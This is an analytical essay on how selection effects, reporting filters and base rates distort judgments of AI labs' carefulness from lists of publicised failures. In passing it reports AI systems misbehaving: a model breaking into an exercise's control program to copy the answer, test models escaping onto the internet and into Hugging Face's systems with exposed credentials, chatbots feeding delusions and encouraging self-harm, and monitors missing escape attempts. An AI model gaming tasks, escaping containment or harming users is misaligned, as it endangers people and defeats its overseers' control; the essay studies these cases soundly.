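# Selection effects and base rates in judging AI labs by their failures

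## The argument from episodes and what a fair sample would need

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. An episode is a publicly known event that someone cites as evidence of how carefully a lab works. Critics keep lists of bad episodes, such as a chatbot making antisemitic remarks, a model breaking out of a test, or a company dropping a safety commitment. Some of these critics expect AI to end in catastrophe, and they cite the lists as evidence that the labs are not careful enough. How well a list supports that claim depends on how episodes get onto it. Bad news spreads further than good news, much of the record comes from leaks and outsiders, and problems that a lab heads off in time are rarely reported.

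### The argument as its proponents make it

The best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was warning about advanced AI years before today's labs existed. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, a machine more capable than any human at almost every mental task. They write that if any company builds one with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare's review).

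Yudkowsky and Soares rest most of their case on a claim about the technology, that training does not give engineers reliable control over what a model ends up pursuing. The labs' conduct is a separate, secondary argument. On a page of the book's online supplement, *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they say that no team using modern methods could build a superintelligence safely, then add that even if one could, it seems "almost unavoidable that an AI company would fumble anyway", "given the level of competence and seriousness we see today". Rejecting the argument from episodes therefore leaves the book's main argument unanswered.

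The argument is that labs have repeatedly been careless with fairly easy things, such as keeping a chatbot civil or a user's email private, so they will also fail at the much harder task of aligning a superintelligence, which means getting it to pursue what people actually want. A commentator quoted by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, reasons the same way from the case of a 14-year-old boy whom a chatbot told to kill himself. The commentator argues that companies that cannot dependably prevent this have little prospect of controlling a system that outdoes every human. Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy instead. In a passage reproduced in SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare betting on humanity's present understanding to betting that alchemists in the year 1100 could build a nuclear reactor.

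An undated memo, MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, gathers about a dozen cases as "clear early indicators" that the technology is hard to control. Six typical episodes, the first three of them from that memo:

- In 2024 OpenAI's model o1, facing a hacking exercise whose target server had failed to start, broke into the program that ran the exercise and copied out the answer.
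- In 2025 ChatGPT told some users to stop taking their medication and fed their delusions.
- In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks.
- In 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT work with users' email, and outsiders quickly found ways to make it leak private messages, as Yudkowsky and Soares recount in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*.
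- Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to plan for a pause in training, as Collman, Rogero and Brewer noted in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*.
- In July 2026 OpenAI models under test got onto the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Some of these entries concern what a company decided and others what a model did, and the same event can serve as evidence of two different things. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Grok on their page about reckless companies, as a case of corner-cutting that did not stop xAI from winning a Defense Department contract. MIRI's memo cites Grok to show that engineers cannot repair what they do not understand, noting that Musk adjusted the chatbot's instructions without success and complained that the problem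 was in the underlying model. Which reading is right hardly matters for a forecast of disaster, but it matters a good deal for judging how careful the labs are. If nobody knows how to make a chatbot behave reliably, careful labs will have episodes too, and counting episodes will do little to distinguish them from careless ones.

Failure at easy tasks may not predict failure at hard ones, because a lab might neglect small things to save its best people for the large ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection with bank passwords. The person who wrote the American guidelines calling for short strings of gibberish apologised for them in 2017, yet in 2025 banks full of security staff still demanded such strings. They argue that no hidden cleverness explains this ("What you see is what there is"), and they suspect there is none at the labs either. But anyone can look at banks' login pages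 and count how many have sensible rules, whereas an outsider cannot survey a lab's test runs that way. The analogy therefore assumes the very point in doubt, that the visible part of a lab's work is typical of the rest.

### Three conclusions from one list

This doubt is about a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some events are more likely than others to enter the record. Restaurant reviews are an everyday example, since delighted or furious diners are more likely to write them than people who had a decent lunch. How much the distortion matters depends on what the reader wants to conclude. People use lists of episodes to argue that failures happen at all, that they are frequent, and that the labs fall below the standard the danger requires.

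Selection does little harm to the claim that failures happen at all, because one true case is enough to prove it. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question of whether reckless companies would be too incompetent to be a threat with "Not in general". They point to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Both remained giants of their industries. Yudkowsky and Soares picked these companies because they fit, but two counterexamples refute a general rule however one finds them. The same page also says that corner-cutting is "often" competitive and that recklessness is "common", which two hand-picked companies cannot show.

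A single episode can prove that a kind of failure occurs, but only if the episode is an example of that kind of failure. After the Hugging Face breach, many people said it proved that current alignment techniques do not work. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher whose comment appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, called that argument invalid because he suspected that OpenAI had never applied alignment training to some of the models involved. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, pointed out that this was a guess. Shlegeris also warned that people worried about AI would "look foolish" if they overclaimed and better evidence then came out. Whether or not he is right about the training, the breach establishes that OpenAI's containment failed.

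Selection does most of its damage to claims about frequency. Yudkowsky and Soares write of "a regular stream of spectacular mishaps", but whether that reflects a high failure rate depends on how many occasions there were on which a failure could have happened. Three burnt loaves are a bad record for a baker who has baked ten, and an excellent one for a baker who has baked ten thousand. MIRI's memo has the same problem at the level of a lab. It cites an estimate by Sharma and colleagues of roughly 76,000 AI conversations a day with "severe reality distortion potential", without saying how many conversations take place in total. To use two invented totals, the rate would be about one in 1,300 if there were 100 million conversations a day, and about one in 13,000 if there were a billion. The raw count still matters because it bears on how many people are exposed, but it cannot show how reliable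 the product is.

A rate needs to be compared with a base rate, which is how often something happens in a comparable group, before anyone considers the details of the case. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a veteran contractor whose records show that one in five of his bridges had some sort of overrun. A client might trust that figure for the next bridge. They also imagine a contractor on his first job who says 20 percent, and they see no reason to believe him. He has no record, so the client would have to use a rate from other people's bridges, and decide whether to count every builder's or only beginners'. The group the client chooses is the reference class, and different choices can give very different answers. Critics of the labs tend to compare them with mature industries. Collman and colleagues, for instance, use petroleum,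 nuclear power and NASA. A defender of the labs could ask for a comparison with the same industries in their first decades instead.

The remaining claim is that the labs fall below the standard the danger demands. Whether a lab's care is adequate for the risks of what it builds can only be judged against a stated standard. Anthropic has a good reputation for safety compared with its competitors, but Yudkowsky and Soares call this "grading on a curve". They propose the standard of structural engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will fail seriously over fifty years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, which is at least 10,000 times as high. The bridge figure is an engineering target for a single structure, while Amodei's is a guess about a whole technology,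 including what his competitors and its users do with it. But even if his guess is a hundred times too high, the corrected lower end of his range would still be a hundred times the engineers' limit.

That comparison did not use a list of episodes, so selection threatens the conclusion only in part. Much of the support comes from what people at the labs say openly. MIRI's memo quotes OpenAI's 2023 statement that it had no solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. That statement is old for this field, but more recent ones support the same conclusion. In July 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested to journalists that companies were struggling to measure everything their models could do, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune*. A statement reprinted by Jack Clark, and signed by chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, among others,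 describes "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Meanwhile, MIRI's *The Problem* stresses that the labs' declared goal is AI that can do anything a human can.

Collman and colleagues reach the same conclusion by reading documents. They reviewed the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated from December 2023 to March 2025. None stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or described any process for assigning probabilities. Readers can check these findings against the full texts, so the findings don't depend on which failures reached the newspapers. The weak point is that Collman and colleagues "posit" that gaps in the public documents reflect real gaps in the labs' plans, although a lab may do more or less than it publishes. Critics also choose which admissions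 to quote. Evidence about whether a lab follows its framework in daily practice still comes from episodes, which have the same sampling problems as before.

### What a fair sample would need

The reporting filter is the series of steps an event must pass through to become public. Somebody has to notice the event, recognise it for what it is, record it and disclose it, and then a newspaper or database has to pick it up. For a stolen bicycle, the owner must see that it is gone, conclude that a thief took it and not a flatmate, and report it. The police must then release the report, and the local paper must find room for it. Most bicycle thefts never get that far, and the ones that do are not a random sample, since a theft from an Olympic cyclist is more likely to make the paper than a theft from anyone else.

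A fair sample first requires a defined population of events, so that everyone agrees on what counts as one, though the sample need not include every event. The Hugging Face breach could count as one event or as about 700, one for each agent that took part in the attack. When OpenAI later disclosed that its models had also used accounts on four other services, some people began to speak of four hacked companies.

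A fair sample also requires knowing how likely a failure is to enter the record and, finally, how often nothing went wrong. If a lab runs *N* tests, *k* failures become public, and each failure has a chance *p* of becoming public, the estimated failure rate is *k* / (*pN*). The rate can't be estimated without both *N* and *p*, however many failures are listed. With 10,000 tests and three public failures, the estimate is 3 in 10,000 if every failure becomes public, and 30 in 10,000 if only one in ten does.

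Comparisons between labs are even less reliable, because *p* can differ from one lab to the next. A lab that has ten failures and publicises nine will look worse than a lab that has fifty and publicises five. People were arguing over such a comparison within days of OpenAI's disclosure. According to Alexander, the more common view was that all the labs were about equally reckless and OpenAI was unlucky to be first. Another commentator, Fiora Starlight, saw a pattern specific to OpenAI and cited three examples. Three examples cannot settle the question unless we also know how hard each lab looks for problems and what fraction of its findings it publishes.

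### Two opposite suspicions

Some readers suspect that the public list exaggerates the problem, while others suspect that it understates it. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that AI systems seem helpful "in the typical case", and typical cases don't make headlines. Many entries in MIRI's memo also come from the labs' own publications or from experiments designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, so a lab that tests thoroughly and publishes the results adds to the list of its own failures. After the breach, Beth Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI credit for testing models that rarely refuse dangerous requests. Such tests are important for knowing what the models can do, but they also raise the odds of an accident. OpenAI could easily have skipped them and reported nothing alarming. Episodes found this way make labs that test more look worse than they are.

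Others suspect that more incidents have happened than the list shows. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander considers the possibility that OpenAI confessed because law enforcement was already investigating, and asks how many times such things have happened "without us knowing about them". Some evidence supports him. According to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut out the last of the agents, and other agents' activity triggered it. Once OpenAI began to search, it found a small number of further cases in which models had used exposed credentials on outside services. These cases suggest that the record makes the labs look better than they are, but the evidence is weak. OpenAI described the cases as less severe, and we can't estimate the total from one company's search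 after one breach.

Both suspicions can be right, because they concern different quantities. In the invented example of 10,000 tests, suppose that 30 failed and three of those failures became public. A newspaper reader who remembers the three and never hears of the 9,970 tests that did not fail may think that one test in ten fails, which is more than thirty times the true rate. The same reader has also missed 27 of the 30 failures.

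## How much a selected list of failures should change a belief

An incomplete list of failures is still evidence, but taking it at face value treats a selected sample as a representative one. Readers can use probability theory to decide how much weight to give the list, but they need to know how the entries were chosen, which compilers rarely explain.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds. If someone thinks a lab is three times as likely to be careless as careful, the odds of carelessness are 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75 percent. The rule is:

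posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a man in a windowless office puts the odds of rain at 1 to 4, then a colleague walks in with a wet umbrella. If wet umbrellas are ten times as common on rainy mornings as on dry ones, the odds become 10 to 4, a probability of about 71 percent.

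Greenberg and M. warn in *How to sort evidence from B.S.* against the common habit of asking only whether an observation is consistent with a hypothesis. Six public failures are consistent with a lab being careless, but if a careful lab were just as likely to have six, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the failures shouldn't change anyone's opinion about whether the lab is careless.

### The arguer who says only true things

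*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007), one of the best-known treatments of selected evidence, describes a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie but lets him leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. Each such fact is valid evidence, but with enough signs to choose from, the arguer could seemingly make a buyer believe anything.

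The buyer should treat the arguer's choice to state a fact as evidence, along with the fact itself, and ask how likely this arguer was to say this if the box is full and how likely if it is empty. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The chance that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on why the speaker mentioned those flips.

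Davis (2019) works out two of the possibilities in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. If the speaker always reports those three flips, whatever they show, each head doubles the odds, so three heads make them 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds fall to 1 to 16, or about 6 percent. The speaker says the same true words in both cases, so a listener who assumes the wrong reporting rule can be badly misled, while one who knows the rule never will be.

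Davis also considers a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time. In ten thousand flips it will still land tails about a hundred times, enough for a long and accurate list of tails. Similarly, if a lab runs enough tests, even a very low failure rate will eventually produce failures for a critic to list.

The weight of a list also depends on how hard its compiler searched. In the comments under his essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's confidence should rise while the clever arguer talks and drop sharply when he stops, because stopping shows that he has run out of points. *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a page of notes on Gwern.net, includes a numerical example by a chat participant called nshepperd. Arguments for a claim vary in quality around an average of 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An arguer offers four with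 qualities from 1.07 to 1.10, all above average on either hypothesis. If these are his best four out of six, the likelihood ratio is 1.29 and they slightly support the claim. If they are his best four out of ten, the ratio is 0.40 and they count against it, since someone with ten to choose from should have found better ones. Likewise, a critic who has searched for years and found nothing worse than a rude chatbot has given some evidence that there was little worse to find, at least in public.

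A compiler's agenda still doesn't justify ignoring a list. Yudkowsky warns that "that argument was filtered" can become an excuse for dismissing anything unwelcome. Someone who already knows the best arguments for his own side has no reason to assume there are more he hasn't seen, so he still has to account for the uncomfortable facts. The blogger dkl9 (2023) adds in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that false claims are usually harder to argue for convincingly, so a strong case from a biased source is still some evidence.

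### Six reported failures

In an invented example, careful labs average 2 serious failures a year, careless labs average 10, and 6 failures at one lab became public this year. The Poisson distribution is the standard model for counts of events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is *m*, the chance of exactly *k* events is *m*^*k* e^(−*m*) / *k*!, where e is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. If each failure independently has the same chance *p* of becoming public, the number of public failures also follows a Poisson distribution, with average *pm*.

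If half of all failures become public at both kinds of lab, careful labs average 1 public failure a year and careless labs 5. The chance of exactly six in a year is then about 0.05 percent for a careful lab and 14.6 percent for a careless one. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a likelihood ratio of (5/1)^6 × e^(−4), or about 286. A reader who began at even odds should then be 99.7 percent sure that the lab is careless.

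Now suppose that careful labs reveal 90 percent of their failures, because they look for them and publish what they find, while careless labs reveal 20 percent. The average numbers of public failures become 1.8 and 2. Six public failures are unusual for either kind of lab, with chances of about 0.8 and 1.2 percent, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.5. The table adds two more cases. The first number in each pair is for careful labs and the second is for careless ones.

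| Share of failures that surface | Average public failures a year | Likelihood ratio for carelessness, given six | Probability of carelessness, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 and 5 | 286 | 99.7% |
| 100% and 100% | 2 and 10 | 5.2 | 84% |
| 90% and 20% | 1.8 and 2 | 1.5 | 61% |
| 90% and 10% | 1.8 and 1 | 0.065 | 6% |

In the last row, six public failures are evidence of care, by about 15 to 1, because careless labs hide so many of their failures. The second row shows that a filter matters even when it treats all labs alike. If every failure became public, a careless lab would have shown about ten, well above six.

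*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) defines one observation as more favourable than another if it raises the estimate of some quantity whatever the observer believed beforehand. Poisson counts have this property, so a higher count always favours a higher average. A higher count of public failures therefore favours a higher average of public failures, but the average of all failures may or may not be higher too, so more public failures don't always mean less care.

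The starting odds matter too. They often come from a base rate, so they depend on the choice of reference class. If a reader starts out thinking that one lab in ten is careless, a likelihood ratio of 286 raises the probability that the lab in question is careless to 97 percent, while a ratio of 1.5 raises it to about 15 percent.

In the example so far, the six failures were all that had surfaced, but a critic compiling a list can choose which failures to include. Suppose that minor events also count, and that a careful lab's public record contains 40 failures and a careless lab's contains 60. A critic who wants six examples can find them in either record, so the reader learns almost nothing from the length of the list (the likelihood ratio is practically 1). The total number of failures would be informative, but the reader doesn't see it.

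### When the reader does not know the filter

A reader who can't tell which row of the table applies can average each kind of lab's chance of six public failures across the plausible rows, then take the ratio. Averaging the likelihood ratios themselves is a mistake. Suppose the first and third rows seem equally plausible for both careful and careless labs. A careful lab then has a 0.42 percent chance of six public failures and a careless lab a 7.9 percent chance, for a likelihood ratio of about 19. That is still considerable evidence, though far weaker than a ratio of 286. Including a third possibility, such as the last row, would change the ratio again.

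Doing this properly for an actual speaker is even harder. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski raises a mathematical problem for the whole Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence. Part of the difficulty is that a listener needs to know why the speaker reported a given fact, which in the worst case requires knowing everything the speaker will go on to say. In practice, readers have to use a rough model of the filter. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, wanted to know which filters are typical in each area of life. For AI labs, that means measuring how often failures get reported, which requires surveys and fixed-question assessments rather than probability theory.

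Consulting more sources helps only if their filters differ. If only one reporter prefers to report heads, her reports will stand out from the others. Davis is more worried about honest people who all leave out the same sort of fact. In his toy model, members of a faction can report any facts they like, but their neighbours punish them for reporting fewer than three facts that suit the faction for every one that doesn't. Outsiders then hear a lopsided account from everyone they ask, even though nobody lies. This could happen among researchers who fear AI or among a lab's employees. Davis's partial remedy is to disclose the filter. As he puts it, "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". A list of failures is much more useful if the critic writes "these are the six worst cases I could find in three years of disclosures".

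Another remedy is to hear both sides. Courts rely on the theory that either the prosecution or the defence will have a motive to present each piece of evidence, and Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers. Critics and labs are less evenly matched than lawyers, since the labs hold most of the records. Adding informed parties can also leave an audience worse off when disclosing verifiable information is costly, because each party may disclose less when others might do it instead, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*.

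### One case, several cases, and bad cases

One true case is enough to prove that failures happen, and to refute a claim that allows no exceptions. Suppose a lab claims that its monitoring would catch any model that left its test environment. If one model leaves unnoticed, the claim is false, no matter how the critic found the case. But the case has to be well documented. If the lab's claim were true, any report of such a case would be mistaken, so the likelihood ratio is large only if such mistaken reports are rare.

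A single missed escape refutes a lab's claim that it would catch such an attempt, but it is weak evidence against the claim that the lab catches nearly all of them. Suppose models attempt a thousand escapes. A monitor that catches 99 percent of them will miss about ten, and one that catches 90 percent will miss about a hundred. Both are almost certain to miss at least one, so a single miss hardly distinguishes them. The claim about rates can be judged only by counting how many attempts the monitor catches and how many it misses.

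Counting failures requires deciding which ones are separate. The calculation above assumed that failures happen independently, so each extra one multiplied the odds by five in the first row of the table. If six public failures all stem from two faults, say a leaked password and a broken alarm, they should count as two. With half of all faults surfacing, the likelihood ratio then falls from 286 to 25 × e^(−4), or 0.46, which slightly favours the careful lab. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that its models had used accounts on four other services. If one weakness in its testing explains all four cases, they are not four independent signs of carelessness, though they may still show that the weakness was serious and that nobody fixed it in time.

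Severity matters for similar reasons, and a bare count ignores it. Take the 90 and 20 percent case, in which six public failures had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and suppose that one public failure in ten harms outsiders at a careful lab and one in two at a careless lab. If four of the six harmed outsiders, that fact alone multiplies the odds of carelessness by about 190, and the combined ratio is close to 300. If none did, that divides the odds by 34, and the six failures become evidence of care. But severity is also subject to selection. Accidents that hurt outsiders are harder to keep quiet, so the public failures at any lab will tend to be worse than its typical ones.

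A critic who lists the worst cases also shows readers how bad the rest could be at most. Milgrom analyses a salesman who has many pieces of data about a product but whose customer can take in only a few. In equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the customer infers that everything else is no better than the least favourable item shown. Similarly, if a critic has listed the six worst events out of forty, the other thirty-four were no worse than the least serious of the six.

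### What silence is worth

What a lab could have reported but did not is also evidence, and an economic argument known as unravelling explains why. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of apples. A box holds between zero and 100 apples, and customers know that the seller knows how many. He isn't allowed to lie, but he can say nothing. If the box held three apples, he could have said that it held at least three, and customers would have paid more. So if he says nothing, they should conclude that it is empty. By the same reasoning, if he says that it holds at least six, they should conclude that it holds exactly six.

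With many sellers, the argument starts with the fullest box. The seller with 100 apples says so, because otherwise buyers would take his box for an average one. The best box among the silent sellers then holds 99, so its owner also gains by disclosing his count. This continues until only the seller with an empty box has no reason to disclose. Grossman found it remarkable that the result holds even for a monopolist who will never see his customers again. Milgrom proved a version in which the buyer is suspicious and can detect any withholding, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything relevant.

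A lab knows roughly how many tests it has run and how many escapes it has detected. If the figures were good, the lab could advertise them, so by the unravelling argument its silence is a bad sign. In this respect the public record makes labs look better than they are. A critic who never mentions how many events he looked at and rejected is open to the same suspicion.

Real sellers often keep quiet, though, and Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, make the failure of unravelling one of the main questions of their review. The argument needs several conditions, and for AI labs most of them are doubtful:

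- Outsiders must be able to check what the seller reports. Milgrom's model goes further and lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no outsider can do for a lab.
- Disclosure must be cheap. Grossman's own exception is a doctor who can't explain his contribution to the study of ulcers without putting the patient through medical school. A lab's test results may be nearly as hard to explain, and they may also help competitors or hackers.
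- Buyers must know that the seller has the information. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, tests of a product sometimes come out inconclusive, so a seller with bad results can stay silent and pass for one whose tests settled nothing.
- Buyers must broadly agree on what counts as good. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when products have several attributes and customers want different things, a firm may hide its quality even if disclosure is free.
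- Buyers must be suspicious enough. In laboratory experiments, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that people with unfavourable information withheld it, and that many of those on the receiving end were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback.

When some of these conditions fail, silence usually becomes weaker evidence without becoming worthless. In a hypothetical group of 100 labs, 50 are careful and 50 are careless. Thirty of each kind have counted their failures, and 20 of each kind have not. If only the 30 careful labs with figures publish them, 70 labs stay silent, of which 50 are careless. A silent lab then has a 71 percent chance of being careless, up from 50 percent. If lawyers persuade half of those 30 careful labs not to publish, the chance rises only to 59 percent. A lab may also be silent because it doesn't know its own record,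 as OpenAI's late alarm over the Hugging Face breach suggests. But by some standards, a company that builds dangerous systems without counting its failures would be inadequate for that reason alone.

### A record with no failures

A lab may also report that it looked for failures and found none. Milgrom gives this as an example of good news, since a period without failure always favours a lower failure rate. How good the news is depends on how many times a failure could have happened (the denominator).

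Under the statistical rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. If each trial fails with probability *r*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. This equals 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. After 300 tests without a failure, the rate is probably below 1 percent, but the tests cannot show that it is below 0.1 percent.

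A strict standard therefore takes a very large record to demonstrate. A lab would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show, from its record alone, that it meets the bridge engineers' limit of 1 in 100,000. Engineers rely on measured loads, tested materials and a theory of how bridges fail, rather than on watching 300,000 bridges for fifty years. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that AI has no equivalent to these methods.

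The rule also assumes that any failure would be noticed. If only one failure in five comes to light, *n* trials without a known failure provide about as much evidence as *n*/5 trials in which every failure would be noticed, and the limit becomes 15/*n*. For 10,000 tests, the limit rises from 0.03 to 0.15 percent. The trials must also resemble the future cases of interest. Ten thousand clean tests of last year's model are weak evidence about a more capable successor, particularly if the successor can recognise a test.

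The record of no AI catastrophes so far covers very few trials. If each year counts as one trial, four years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only an annual risk above about 53 percent. (This figure uses the exact formula because 3/*n* is a poor approximation for so few trials.) Someone who believes the annual risk is 10 percent would have given four such years about a two in three chance.

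## News coverage and the incident databases built on it

Most people hear about AI failures through the news, and the public databases that collect them draw mainly on news reports. A critic who picks examples from a database therefore selects from events that journalists decided to report. Journalists favour some kinds of failure over others, and the number of entries depends on how much people use AI as well as on how often it goes wrong.

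### How strongly readers prefer bad news

In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used experiments run by Upworthy, a website known for clickbait, to measure how negative words in headlines affect clicks. Upworthy's editors wrote several headlines for the same story and showed them to visitors at random. The researchers analysed 12,448 of these experiments, in which visitors saw headlines 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times, and used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1 percent.

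The effect is small. The average click rate was 1.39 percent, and one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42 percent, or 32 extra clicks for every 100,000 times a headline appears. The evidence is fairly strong, since Robertson and colleagues registered their hypotheses before they received the data for the main test, and the result held up in further checks. But the dictionary is crude and treats "kind" as a positive word even in "kind of important".

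A more serious limit is that each experiment compared different headlines for the same story, so the results don't show whether readers would rather read about an AI failure than an AI success. Upworthy's editors also didn't write mostly gloomy headlines, since positive words were slightly more common than negative ones (2.83 percent of all words versus 2.62 percent).

The choice of which events to cover probably matters more. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, an article about how social psychology portrays human nature, summarises research on that choice and reports that editors tend to give the front page to negative, large and unexpected events. It also reports that viewers in different countries have stronger physical reactions to negative news than to positive news. Readers then add to this selection by sharing more of the bad news, as the title of *Negative online news articles are shared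 more to social media* states.

Journalists' preference for unexpected events may affect a list of AI failures as much as their preference for bad ones. They will cover the first chatbot to invent a refund policy but not the thousandth, so a type of failure can disappear from the news while it is becoming more common.

Much AI news may be promotional, because so many stories start as product announcements, and someone who reads all of it may come away with too rosy a view of the companies. But those stories do little to offset the negative impression of a reader who sees only a list of failures. They would shorten the list only if journalists passed over failures to write about launches.

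### Who fills the databases

The two best-known collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which a community of contributors fills, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each one works. When the paper was written, the AIID held 1,460 incidents. The OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

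The AIID had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84 percent of them. Most of these contributors submit articles they have read, though some also run keyword searches. Human editors then decide what counts as an incident. The database's contents therefore depend partly on what those 123 people read.

The OECD monitor is larger because software collects its entries. A news service supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and irrelevant material. The software compares articles only within a four-day window, so the same event can get a second entry when a newspaper returns to it months later. Some general articles about trends are also recorded as single events.

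Many entries have little to do with how carefully a frontier lab works, so the total number of incidents is not a count of the labs' failures. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the AIID, the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC Repository. After merging duplicates and removing OECD reports in which no harm occurred, they had 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. Malicious use, such as scams and political deepfakes, made up 43 percent of these, and in nearly half of those cases the records named no organisation that had supplied or used the AI. Only 13 percent of the incidents were mainly about an AI system's own safety, failures or limitations.

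### Six filters in a row

Mengesha and colleagues divide the reporting filter into six stages. As before, the first five run from someone noticing the harm to a database picking up the report. At the sixth, the report must also meet the database's definition of an incident.

Biases at successive stages multiply. If 80 percent of one kind of event and 50 percent of another get through each of six stages, 26 percent of the first kind and 1.6 percent of the second reach the database. The first kind would then look about 17 times as common as the second even if both happened equally often.

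The databases also have no denominator. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines exposure (the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations with a chatbot), harm per exposure, and the chance that a harm is recorded. If recorded incidents double in a year, any one of the three may have doubled.

### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the three quantities in one case. They asked how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

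In the AIID, a language model found two matching entries for 2024, both individual suicides, and twelve for 2025. The 2025 entries included six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three articles that each covered many cases. The model also estimated how many harms each entry described, and its total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two of the articles covering many cases account for almost all of the increase. One of them was based on OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so a company that published no such figure would have added nothing to the total.

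The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the true totals from other sources. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to all American chatbot users, an estimated 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They estimated the share of bad replies from OpenAI's tests of its own models, at about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

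| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
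| Estimated share of conversations with a bad reply | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

By these estimates, the number of bad replies rose by about two-thirds, while the chance of getting one in a given conversation fell by almost half. The companies' products may therefore have been getting safer per conversation, even though a reader who looked only at the OECD entries would think the problem had grown almost tenfold.

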